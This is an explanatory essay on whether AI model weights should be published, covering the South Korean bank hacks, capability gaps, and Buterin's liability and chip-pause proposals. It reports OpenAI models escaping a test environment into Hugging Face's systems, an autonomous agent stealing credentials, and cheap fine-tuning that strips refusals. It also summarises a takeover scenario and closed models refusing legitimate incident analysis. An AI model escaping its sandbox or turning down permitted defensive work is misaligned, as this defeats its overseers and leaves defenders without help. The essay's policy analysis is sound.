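# Liability, Chip Controls and Pauses as Alternatives to Withholding AI Model Weights

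## Open-weight models and what changes once they are released

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone may download, alter and run on their own machines. The weights are the numbers that the model learns in training. Many of the best-known AI systems are closed, which means that the developer keeps the weights private and customers use the model over the internet. Once a developer has published weights, nobody can recall the copies, so governments and companies disagree about whether developers should publish the weights of the most capable models. Some people who want weights to stay open would instead address misuse through legal liability for harm, chips that an authority could switch off, or a slowdown that begins when AI reaches a set level of ability.

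### What a download contains

A language model is a set of files. A fairly short program specifies a sequence of multiplications and additions, and the weights, or parameters, are the numbers it uses. Before training, these numbers are random. Training software gives the model a piece of text, measures how badly it predicted the next word, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The model's abilities come from this process rather than from hand-written code, and they are stored in the weights, so anyone who copies the files gets all of them. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was the largest open-weight model at its release, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026). Others are far smaller. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key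 to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that some open models need specialised hardware and some fit on a personal device.

Users of a closed model never receive its weights. They send requests to computers controlled by the developer or a licensed host, which run the model and return only the answer. This gives the developer four controls over misuse, and letting people download the weights weakens or removes each of them.

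Developers train models to decline certain requests, such as requests for malicious software, and often add separate filters that scan inputs and outputs. Someone who downloads the weights gets the trained refusals but not the filters, which stay on the company's servers. Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) can remove the refusals at a small fraction of the original cost. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes refusal training as "often easily reversible" for anyone with the weights. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, put the cost of removing refusals from the newest model by the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, at a few thousand dollars of computing.

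A company that sees every request can look for patterns of abuse and ban the people behind them. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes how staff found and banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose Korean-language operators were trying to develop malware. A banned user can open another account or go to another company. But a company can't monitor or ban someone running a downloaded model, because that person needs no account and their requests never leave their own machine.

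The last control is withdrawal. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The order worked immediately, but if a developer had already published its weights, the same order could at most stop further downloads from the developer's own page.

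Losing these controls is also much of what makes open models useful. AISI notes that an organisation can keep its data in-house, adapt the model to its own tasks, and rely on a version that no provider will change or retire. An incident in July 2026 also showed that refusals meant to block attackers can block their victims. OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused on security grounds, so the company used open models that it could run itself.

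### From weights to harm: the South Korean bank attacks

A rule could act at six points between a published model and a person harmed by it: the developer, the download site, the cloud host, the chip, the user and the target. A series of break-ins at South Korean banks in late September and early October 2026 involved all six. The US security firm CrowdStrike traced the attacker's servers and recovered records of the AI sessions, which it described in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). In *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026), Adam Meyers, who oversees the CrowdStrike team that investigated, answered "All of it" when asked what AI had enabled this relatively unskilled attacker to do.

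The attacker used tools from two developers. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained and published V4.1-Flash, the attacker's main model. A Chinese security engineer with the handle Autumn wrote ARTEX, a program that connects to an outside language model and uses it to probe networks for weaknesses. Autumn put the program on the code-sharing site GitHub with a notice against testing real online systems, according to Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026), but the notice had no visible effect. A law could target developers like these by requiring tests before release, forbidding the release, or making them pay for harm afterwards.

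The download site's operators could remove a dangerous file or ask who is downloading it. ARTEX's GitHub page went down and Autumn announced an end to public versions and support, but this happened after investigators had linked the tool to the attacks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). These steps would not stop copies that people already had from running.

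The cloud host matters in this case because the attacker probably never held DeepSeek's weights. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike's researchers thought the attacker "likely" reached the model through a reseller of AI access. A host can watch requests, demand identification and cut a customer off, as the developer of a closed model can. But any firm with enough chips can offer an open-weight model, so a customer turned away by one host can try another. The attacker also used GLM-5.3, Zhipu's open model, and Grok 4.6 in other sessions, so losing one supplier need not have ended the campaign.

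The host relied on chips in a data centre. Rules on chips could decide who may buy them, require proof of where they are, or provide a way to stop them from running. No such rule played a part in the Korean case. Much of the interest in chip controls comes from the fact that an attacker who has downloaded a model doesn't need a host but still needs chips.

Criminal law already forbids users from breaking into banks, but in the attacks on South Korean banks the difficulty was finding the attacker. Lee (2026) reported in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* that police had identified 28 internet addresses connected with the attacks, most of which served to hide the attacker's traces. The best clue was a résumé that the attacker had asked an AI tool to draft for a 26-year-old security researcher in the Chinese province of Guangdong, but an earlier entry gave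 a birth date that would have made the same person 19. Even with a firm identification, South Korean police would have needed China's help to make an arrest.

Finally, the targets were financial companies. Regulators confirmed incidents at 16 of them, which exposed the personal information of roughly 100,000 people. According to Moon, the attacker got into several firms through supporting systems for employees or loan brokers, and Meyers attributed the attack's success to those systems' poor security. Security rules for banks would have applied whichever model the attacker chose. South Korea's parliament summoned the heads of five large banks to answer for the lapses.

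If the attacker had instead downloaded V4.1-Flash and run it on their own machines, no host would have been involved, and the developer and the download site could have done nothing about that copy after the download. Any remaining controls would have had to apply to the chip, the user or the target.

### Five kinds of holder

A holder is anyone who has a copy of a model's weights. Holders differ greatly in what they can run and in whether a court or regulator can find them, so a measure that works well on one may have no effect on another. Most holders fall into one of five kinds.

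- A law-abiding business runs the model for its own work. The House Homeland Security Committee, looking into why American firms adopt Chinese models, took documents or briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Firms like these have a known address and money to lose, and they will mostly obey a rule once they know that it applies to them.
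- A hosting company runs the model for other people and charges for it. On the day Kimi K3's weights came out, Willison (2026) found seven providers already offering it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. K3's licence obliges larger businesses of this sort, those with revenue above $20 million over twelve months, to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot AI, the model's developer. The term binds hosts that care about licences.
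- A private person has consumer hardware, such as a gaming computer or a good laptop. Kimi K3 is far too big for that, but small models improve quickly: in August 2025 the research group behind Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models which fit on a consumer graphics chip match the best AI of a year earlier, or of less than a year.
- A criminal group rents computing power under a false name or steals it. CrowdStrike (2026), in its yearly threat report, describes thieves who hijacked access to an AI service and sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. SiliconANGLE tells of intruders who mined about $41,000 of cryptocurrency on a technology company's rented machines and changed the settings so that the victim could not take them back. Intruders with that sort of access could run a language model instead, if the machines were suitable.
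- A state or its military has its own computers and, within its borders, writes the law. Kimsuky, a North Korean state hacking group, runs language models offline, according to The Block's *North Korea's Kimsuky integrates AI into cyberattacks targeting crypto and finance* (2026), which relays findings by the South Korean security firm Genians.

The categories can overlap. A host may unknowingly rent machines to a criminal, and a state may use criminals as cover. If CrowdStrike is right about the reseller, the Korean attacker was a host's customer and so did not hold DeepSeek's weights.

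### How far open models trail closed ones

Most of the strongest open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese. Hedlin's September list includes GLM-5.3 (Zhipu), Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 (Alibaba). To measure how far they trail closed models, researchers find the closed model that scored about the same on a set of tests and count the months between the two releases.

Scott Alexander estimates in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that open models trail the best closed models by about six months. He adds that this gap has held for several years and will probably last. Measurements roughly match his estimate, though the gap varies by skill. Using an index that combines many tests into one scale, Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had lagged by an average of four months since January, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.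 Its latest estimate for cyber skills, from October 16, is longer, with GLM-5.3 matching the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

AISI's July study helps explain such numbers. Its staff gave models 70 short tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding a flaw in a website, and allowed five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. The staff also ran models on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The simulated network had no defenders, and AISI treats that result as the weaker evidence. The open models were cheaper to use. A long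 run on the network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro also got less far.

AISI's July figure and Epoch AI's October figure come from different tests and different models, so they don't show that the gap narrowed and then widened. Public tests may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The same analysis notes that open models can also score too low, because testers often reach them through outside hosts, where the setup may be faulty.

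The House Homeland Security Committee is more alarmed, and holds that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. It cites a September report from an American developer that Zhipu's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That gap is still close to six months, but a model that far behind can now do more damage. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could take Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

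If open models stay about half a year behind closed ones, withholding a closed model's weights delays the public's ability to download a model with similar abilities by about that long, or longer if open-model developers also withhold theirs. AISI calls this interval preparation time for defenders.

### Kimi K3 and the dispute in Washington

Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, unveiled Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, years into the argument over open weights. The model came close to the best American systems at a fraction of the price. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that within days Moonshot ran so short of computing capacity that it stopped taking new subscribers, and notes that published weights would let other organisations host the model. Moonshot published the weights on Hugging Face on July 27.

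By then K3 had rattled investors, and officials in Washington had raised the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026). Some officials also accused Chinese laboratories of distillation, or training their models on the outputs of American ones. The options under discussion included public warnings about security and limits on government purchasing, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department had earlier considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would in effect have cut off American access to their technology without a licence. On July 24 Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies published a letter defending open weights. Anthropic declined to sign it but denied wanting a ban.

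Little binding action followed. Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had not listed any laboratory over distillation or banned Chinese open models in general. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a voluntary White House scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of new models reportedly covered certain closed models but not open ones.

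The House Homeland Security Committee returned to the subject on November 20 and compared models to equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer. Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove Huawei and similar equipment from American networks. Technicians could at least find that hardware and take it out, but a model, the Committee observed, "can be downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products."

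The weights of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are already public, and no later decision about releases will change who has them. Which of the five kinds of holder, if any, can liability, chip controls or a pause reach?

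## Vitalik Buterin's case for liability and a compute pause

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wants capable AI models to stay widely available. He also thinks that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could destroy humanity or permanently end its control over its own future. In January 2025 he proposed two measures in case that danger is only a few years away: legal liability for harm, and industrial chips that stop running unless international bodies renew their permission every week.

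### From defensive technology to regulation

Both measures were late additions to a programme about building things. Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, answered a manifesto in which the investor Marc Andreessen called for more enthusiasm about technology and for markets to build it. Buterin shared much of the enthusiasm, but argued that some technologies improve the world far more reliably than others and that profit-seeking won't automatically favour them. He called his programme d/acc, for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Its supporters try to speed up technologies that protect people, such as air filtering against infections or software with mathematical proofs of its security, so long as these don't give more power to a central authority. Buterin thinks protection and decentralisation support each other, because where attacking is easier than defending,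 he expects either constant danger or a ruler who takes power as everyone's protector and then keeps it.

Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, responded to the criticism he had found most compelling, which came from people working on AI safety. They argued that the world could build all these defences if strong AI were fifty years away, but would run out of time if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three. In that case, they said, governments must also slow the dangerous work, with rules strong enough to upset powerful people. Buterin conceded that he had offered only vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence. He therefore asked what regulation he would support in "the least convenient world", where the risk is high and superintelligence may be five years away.

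Buterin was already sceptical of slowing technology down. He thinks delay has large downsides and that, unless someone controls the whole world, whoever cheats gets ahead. He accepts that nuclear non-proliferation has worked so far, but thinks such strategies can't work forever. This helps explain why the pause he later proposes would last a year or two.

He also had two worries about AI regulation. The first was that legislators fit rules too closely to current technology. His example was SB 1047, a failed California bill that covered models costing over $100 million to train, or over $10 million to fine-tune. Their developers would have had to run safety tests before release and would have been liable if they took too little care. Buterin disagreed with opponents who called the bill a threat to open source, since even Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, probably cost too little for the bill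 to apply. He objected instead to using training cost as a measure of danger. DeepSeek had just trained V3, a model of near-leading quality, for about $6 million, and with models like OpenAI's o1, developers were moving their spending from training to inference (running the finished model). A dangerous model could soon cost much less to train than legislators had assumed.

Buterin's second worry is that a government that passes a safety law will by default exempt its own military and the companies that work closely with it. He considers militaries the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe.

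### Liability, starting with the user

Under a liability rule, people who suffer legally recognised damage can sue whoever caused it. Legislators don't have to decide in advance which models are dangerous, so the rule is less likely to go out of date. Buterin notes that libertarian-leaning economists often favour liability for this reason. He accepts that liability doesn't address his second worry, because militaries are in practice above the law.

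A victim could sue the developer who built the model, the deployer who offered it as a service, or the user. Buterin would start with the user, who decides how the model is used, which developers often cannot predict. He also expects user liability to change what companies build, because users who must pay for the harm an AI causes will want tools that keep responding to instructions. Buterin calls such tools "mecha suits for the human mind" and would much rather see companies build them than AI that sustains itself and pursues its own course.

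A company that might have to pay for anything its customers do will protect itself. It may keep its source closed, demand identification, monitor what people type or refuse to serve whole regions of the world. Buterin's remaining reason for placing liability close to the final use is that it gives companies less incentive to do these things. By the same logic, a developer liable for what anyone with a copy does would have a strong incentive never to publish weights.

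The argument about tools works better for accidents than for crimes. Buterin writes that an obedient tool would not do anything catastrophic unless its user wanted it to. The person who attacked the South Korean banks wanted the result, and a more obedient model would have been just as useful to them.

Another familiar objection is that users may be poor or anonymous, so nobody can pay for a catastrophe. Buterin replies that people overstate this. Some users are too small to sue, but a developer's average customer isn't, and customers with money to lose will prefer products that offer some assurance against large claims. Developers would therefore have a commercial reason to make their models safer even if no victim ever sued them. He still considers the objection valid and concludes that the law must also give someone with resources a reason to take care.

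This commercial pressure cannot fully prevent misuse when a model's weights are open. A law-abiding business may insist on a model that refuses to write malicious software, and the developer may oblige, but a criminal group can download the same model and cheaply fine-tune the refusals away.

Deployers and developers are the obvious parties with resources, and Buterin finds it reasonable to make deployers liable. People often object that this would not work for open models, since there is no deployer to sue when someone runs a downloaded model at home. Buterin calls the problem manageable. He argues that the most powerful models will probably be closed anyway, and that if they are open, deployer liability won't be very useful but won't do much harm either. He says much the same of developer liability, but adds that open models have a "speed-bump", because a user must first fine-tune the model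 to make it do something the developer had ruled out.

His prediction has held up so far, since the best open models still trail the closed ones. But an attacker doesn't need the strongest model, as the South Korean break-ins showed. Buterin says deployer liability would do little harm, which is meant to reassure people who fear for open source. Someone injured by a criminal using a downloaded model would still have nobody to collect damages from.

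Buterin's argument rests on a general principle, which he describes as a "tax" on control. People may build things they control or things they don't, but those who keep control must use part of it, say 20%, for the public's purposes. The operator of a closed model keeps power over how customers use it, so the law could require it to use some of that power to prevent harm. A developer who publishes the weights gives up most of that power and, on the natural reading of the principle, most of the duty. This suits people who want open models to survive, but it also means that a company could shed responsibility for a dangerous model by releasing it, which is nearly the opposite of what people who worry about irreversible releases would want.

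Buterin also suggests holding owners liable for any equipment that an AI hacks while causing a catastrophe, because that would push them to secure their machines. He doesn't want liability everywhere, though, since fear of lawsuits would keep small innovators out.

### Chips that need weekly permission

Buterin would turn to hardware only if he became convinced that liability was too weak. The aim would be a standing ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one to two years at a critical moment, which he calls a soft pause. He thinks that a year in "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. (He writes that the value of one or two years "should not be overstated", but the argument only makes sense if he meant "understated".)

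The plainer way to do this is to register AI hardware, verify where it is, and order the owners to switch it off when the time comes. Buterin prefers a version that relies on digital signatures. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, though anyone can check it with a matching public key. His scheme would work roughly like this:

1. Manufacturers put a trusted security chip into every piece of industrial-scale AI hardware. It can check the signatures of three major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties.
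2. Once a week, each body decides whether to sign a message that in effect permits another week of operation.
3. The security chip collects the signatures over the internet and checks them. With all three, the hardware keeps running.
4. If even one is missing, the hardware stops.

Under this arrangement, any one of the three bodies could halt the world's industrial AI by declining to sign. Nobody would have to negotiate a shutdown order or persuade a company to obey it.

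The signatures would be the same for every device. The signed message names no owner and no machine, so the codes that keep a university's hardware running would work equally well in an army's, and the bodies could not authorise one without authorising the other. They might still try to pass the week's codes to a favoured army in private. Buterin has an optional addition that would deal with this: the hardware could also demand proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a shared public record, where everyone else could pick them up too. (He suggests a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true while revealing nothing else.)

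Shared signatures are Buterin's answer to the worry about militaries. Legislators who order a shutdown by law can write in exceptions, and he expects them to keep adding more until militaries are exempt. If all the hardware depends on the same signatures, there is no list of exceptions to extend. A government could still have hardware made without the security chip, and Buterin relies on random inspections to prevent this. He therefore claims only that exemptions would be difficult.

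Buterin leaves consumer hardware out. Cutting compute by 90 to 99% doesn't require reaching every machine, so nobody would have to put kill switches in laptops or force harsh measures on small countries. He counts the nuisance of having to go online every week as an advantage, because it would turn people against extending the scheme to their own computers.

Buterin also offers the scheme as an answer to the worry about outdated rules. He argues that AI quality has depended heavily on compute over several generations, especially in the early versions of a new approach. He thinks cutting the world's compute by 90% to 99% could decide a fast-moving struggle between a runaway AI and the people trying to stop it. He adds that the switch would place little burden on developers until someone used it.

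A soft pause would work better against a runaway AI that needs whole data centres than against a person with a downloaded model. Hosting companies would go offline, as would businesses running large models on their own industrial hardware. Criminal groups that rent or steal time on such machines would lose access too. But the pause would deliberately spare a private person running a small model on a gaming computer, and it would affect a state only to the extent that its chips carried the security hardware.

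Nobody could use the switch against a single model either. The feature that prevents exemptions for armies also prevents the three bodies from stopping every copy of GLM-5.3, for example, while letting hospitals keep using a different model. They would have to shut down all lawful work on the same class of hardware. People might accept that to avert a takeover, but probably not in response to a series of bank break-ins.

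Buterin contrasts his proposal with export controls, the usual way for governments to regulate AI chips, which he says come with a philosophy of "we trust our side, but not the other side". He cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who has advocated that the United States race to a decisive lead and then essentially force China to sign a limit on how much hardware it may run. Buterin thinks this approach could combine the dangers of an arms race with those of concentrated power. If limits are necessary, he would rather limit everyone equally and do the hard work of getting rivals to cooperate.

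Buterin acknowledges that liability and the hardware switch both have gaps and can only be stopgaps. He writes that if something is possible on a supercomputer today, it will probably be possible on a laptop in five years, and his scheme doesn't cover laptops. Published weights make this worse, because someone with a copy too large for their computer in 2026 can keep it and run it on a better one later. The two measures are meant to give people time to build defences against hacking, engineered disease and persuasion, which he thinks an AI might use to take power. Liability can also speed up those defences. For example, Taiwan has experimented with liability for false advertising, which Buterin sees as a way to encourage defence against manipulation.

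### The argument with Daniel Kokotajlo

Six months later Buterin explained more fully why openness might make people safer, in an essay responding to *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published that scenario in April 2025 with Scott Alexander and others. In its darker branch, the leading American and Chinese AIs give way to a single system called Consensus-1. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 infects the world's major cities with biological weapons that spread quietly, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Buterin's essay on the forum LessWrong and commented on it passage by passage.

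Buterin expects superintelligence later than the scenario does, but for the sake of argument he mostly accepts its pace. He objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay about where they are now, even though the scenario has cancer and ageing cured by 2029. In a rough calculation for disease, he assumes that cleaner air cuts transmission fourfold, instant testing cuts it threefold because infected people isolate, and a general boost to the immune system cuts it by a factor of 1.5. Together these cut transmission by a factor of 18, which he gives as 10 to 20 and thinks would stop even measles from spreading. These figures are guesses, but they show why he doubts that an attacker could count on a clean victory. An AI that already holds a powerful position might not attack without that assurance.

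Buterin makes a similar case about computer security. An attacker who alone has a superhuman bug-finder will find a great many bugs, but if everyone has one, software companies will run it on their own code before release and the attacker will find little left. He wants people to counter persuasion with AI on their own devices that is loyal to them and can warn them when someone is manipulating them.

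All of these defences depend on capable AI being in many hands, so Buterin defends open weights. He argues that spreading the technology preserves a balance of power. Opponents of open weights often assume that defence is hopeless and that the only safe course is for a well-meaning developer to get far ahead. Buterin replies that defence is hopeless "precisely in those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead". He stops short of saying that pushing the most advanced AI forward is good as long as the developer does it openly.

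In the same essay he supports slowing the development of superintelligence. He would rather it arrive in ten years than in three, and in thirty rather than ten. He thinks the least intrusive and most robust method is probably a treaty on the most advanced hardware, and that much of the technology needed to verify it would also help secure computers against attack. He insists that militaries must not be exempt, since progress by militaries alone could make the world more dangerous. In principle the treaty is compatible with open weights, because a limit on the largest installations would hold the leaders back while published models would help everyone else keep up.

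Whether the others can keep up depends on how AI improves. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, Buterin pointed out that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same. If growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. A leader that stays six months ahead of a rival is twice as capable when capability doubles every six months, but 64 times as capable when it doubles every month.

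That is close to Kokotajlo's main doubt. He accepts that a rival with a friendly superintelligence could foil any particular attack by preparing for it. But he expects AI to improve so fast that a rival six months behind probably wouldn't survive. The stronger AI might think of a strategy the defenders had missed, or sabotage their preparations. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. Even then, at least one of them would need an AI that shared human goals, and he expects the extra work this requires to set a company back by more than three months. In his scenario, the trailing companies have also either merged with the leader or raced just as recklessly and built untrustworthy AIs of their own.

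Kokotajlo also doubts that defence alone would be enough. Even if France's power grid and networks could resist superintelligent hacking, France would still have to beat an army of robots and drones built by the combined economies of the United States and China. Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves". Kokotajlo agrees where that's feasible, but points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because nobody can armour everyone.

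However, when Buterin wrote that an "open source bad" mentality becomes more risky, Kokotajlo answered, "I agree with this actually". He also shares Buterin's fear of relying on one dominant AI, and wants countries to govern advanced AI together. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a plan his group had by July 2026 for joint American and Chinese control over the supply of new chips, so he and Buterin now agree on much about hardware.

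Among the other commenters, the AI researcher Tom Davidson thought a six-month lag "seems fine", because an AI would need years to build the physical means for a takeover, and the second-best AI could use those years too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk who had not yet read Buterin's essay, challenged anyone who expects defence to stay ahead. Some people had developed psychosis in conversation with chatbots, and he asked where the AI was that could talk them out of it, and why nobody had built it beforehand. Yonathan Arbel observed that people were already stripping the refusals from many open models, and that the next leap might come from an insight that doesn't need massive compute. Such a leap would weaken both Buterin's hardware switch and his case for openness.

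Events in 2026 offer some support to both Buterin and Yudkowsky. Hugging Face relied on open models to investigate the July break-in. The South Korean banks could have looked for weaknesses with the same open models their attacker used, but publishing a defensive tool doesn't make anyone use it, and the attacker still found plenty of weaknesses.

Kokotajlo's doubt about trailing AIs also matters less for this kind of crime than for a takeover. A thief with an open model is also about six months behind the frontier. The target bank can run the same model or pay for a better closed one.

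### Sanders, Plan C and the open-weight laboratories

In December 2025, US Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to the construction of large AI data centres. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez turned the idea into a bill in March 2026 (Daly, 2026, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*). Buterin had replied to Sanders's December call on X. According to Basu (2025, *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*), he argued that instead of slowing AI down now, policymakers and engineers should build a "pause button" that could cut computing power by 90 to 99% if the risks grew more acute. He also wanted them to treat very large data centres differently from small or decentralised systems.

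This is the January 2025 proposal again. A moratorium on construction stops companies from adding computing power but leaves every existing data centre running, whereas Buterin would let companies keep building on the condition that someone could later turn nearly all of the computing power off. His answer to Sanders conflicts slightly with his statement that July that slowing superintelligence down is good. Most likely, he wants the means to slow down in place early but used only in an emergency.

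By late 2026, Buterin was arguing mainly against people who hope a careful company will win the AI race. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) responds to Scott Alexander and claims only "medium confidence" in his whole argument. SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness") is the idea that employees who think their AI company is building something that could end the world should resign and publicly explain why. Alexander opposes this and wants to keep open the option of Plan C, in which safety-conscious companies race ahead to widen their lead, then pause together just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent. During the pause they work on making one system safe, and they release it at the last moment before less careful rivals catch up.

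Buterin considers this functionally the same as the cruder wish to see one's own country dominate. He asks people to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, and Plan C does badly by that standard. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) summarises his argument that if several laboratories adopted the plan, each would see the others' speed as a threat. A plan intended for safety would then become another race.

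Because he distrusts any single winner, Buterin also has "sympathy for open-weights labs in China and elsewhere", and he finds it hard to take seriously the people who call them "distillation attackers". He thinks that published weights reduce the advantage of closed laboratories and give more people access to defensive tools, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026). Without them, countries that have no leading AI company would depend on a handful of foreign firms, and he sees no enforceable promise that those firms would share the gains.

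Even so, he has considered what he would do if he were more convinced that superintelligence is coming and more opposed to open weights. EconoTimes reports that he suggested a "transparent sandbox", in which several jurisdictions would each physically hold part of a model's weights, so that it would be harder for any one organisation to control them all. Nobody could then secretly copy the whole model or remove its refusals. The arrangement could work only for models with unpublished weights, which rules out Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

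## The case for open release and a response after harm

Buterin defends open weights because he distrusts any single winner of the AI race. In the summer of 2026, more than 270 companies and organisations signed a letter against restricting release, which presents open models as good for business and security. Its argument depends on defenders gaining at least as much from open models as attackers do. Scott Alexander argued that same summer that people who worry about AI would waste their influence by fighting for a ban now. He expects criminals to do real damage with open models and governments to restrict them in response, but his argument holds only if a small disaster comes before a large one.

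### The industry letter

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is the July 24 version of the letter, from three days before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights. The signatories compare open-weight models to open-source software, which began as a challenge to companies that guarded their code and now supports most of the internet. They expect startups and universities to build on advanced models without paying to train their own. A business could run a small, cheap model for routine work, buy the best model only for hard problems, and switch suppliers without losing what it had built.

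The signatories call the risks of open weights "real and distinct". They concede that a developer loses control of weights on release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They add that many separate teams can look for and repair faults in an open model, whereas outsiders may never learn of the faults in a closed one. And if everyone relies on a few closed models, one failure or break-in could harm everyone.

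The signatories therefore favour protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". They don't say how much harm would be enough, who would have to demonstrate it, or what protection would still work on a model that is already public. The last gap is the most serious, given what they concede about release, because a rule made after a model causes harm can cover its successors but comes too late for that model.

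The letter had 25 signatories at launch, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and CrowdStrike. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, says Microsoft led the effort and counts 235 companies by August 2. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a later copy of the same letter, gives a total of more than 270 on August 3, with Amazon, Google and OpenAI among the additions.

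Many of the signatories stood to make or save money from open models. Nvidia sells chips, which anyone running their own model needs, and it agreed in September to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, according to Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026). Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computing power, and Moonshot was negotiating with all three to host Kimi K3 and share the revenue, according to a Reuters report cited by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. DoorDash, another signatory, was among the companies that the House Homeland Security Committee questioned about Chinese models. A software trade group was still citing lower costs on December 2, when it asked lawmakers to preserve access to open models, according to Dille's *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026).

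None of this makes the argument wrong, and the other side has interests too. Anthropic, the most prominent company that refused to sign, sells closed models that compete with cheap open ones, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denies that protecting the business is his goal. OpenAI and Google, which also sell closed models, did sign. OpenAI's support had limits. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that on August 17 the company's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with near-leading cyber skills would likely "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to the launch page of GLM-5.3.

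### How Hugging Face used an open model

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published eight days before the letter, is the best evidence for the claim about defenders. It describes how an autonomous AI system broke in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company's monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort alerts, flagged the intrusion. Staff then had to reconstruct the attacker's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events.

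The closed models that the staff tried first refused because analysing an attack means submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an intruder. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. The attacker's data and the credentials in the log never left the company's systems. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models that refused much of the work as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

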